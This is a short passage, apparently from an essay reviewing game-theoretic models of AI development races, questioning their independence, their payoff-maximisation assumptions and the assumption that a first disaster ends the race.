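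Agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Several build directly on *Racing to the Precipice*, and most assume that players maximise their expected payoffs, which the volunteers did not seem to do. Sugden also warned that comparing models with one another teaches us only about models, and that we still need a further inference to draw conclusions about the world.

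Many of the models also assume that the first disaster ends the race. The attack on Hugging Face caused little damage, and within months it had contributed to Amodei's call for a slowdown. If labs learn from small accidents like this one, a race may slow down before a large accident happens, though it may be reasonable to leave small ones out of the models if they are rare or come too late. Adding accidents of different sizes to a race model would show which results in the table depend on this assumption.
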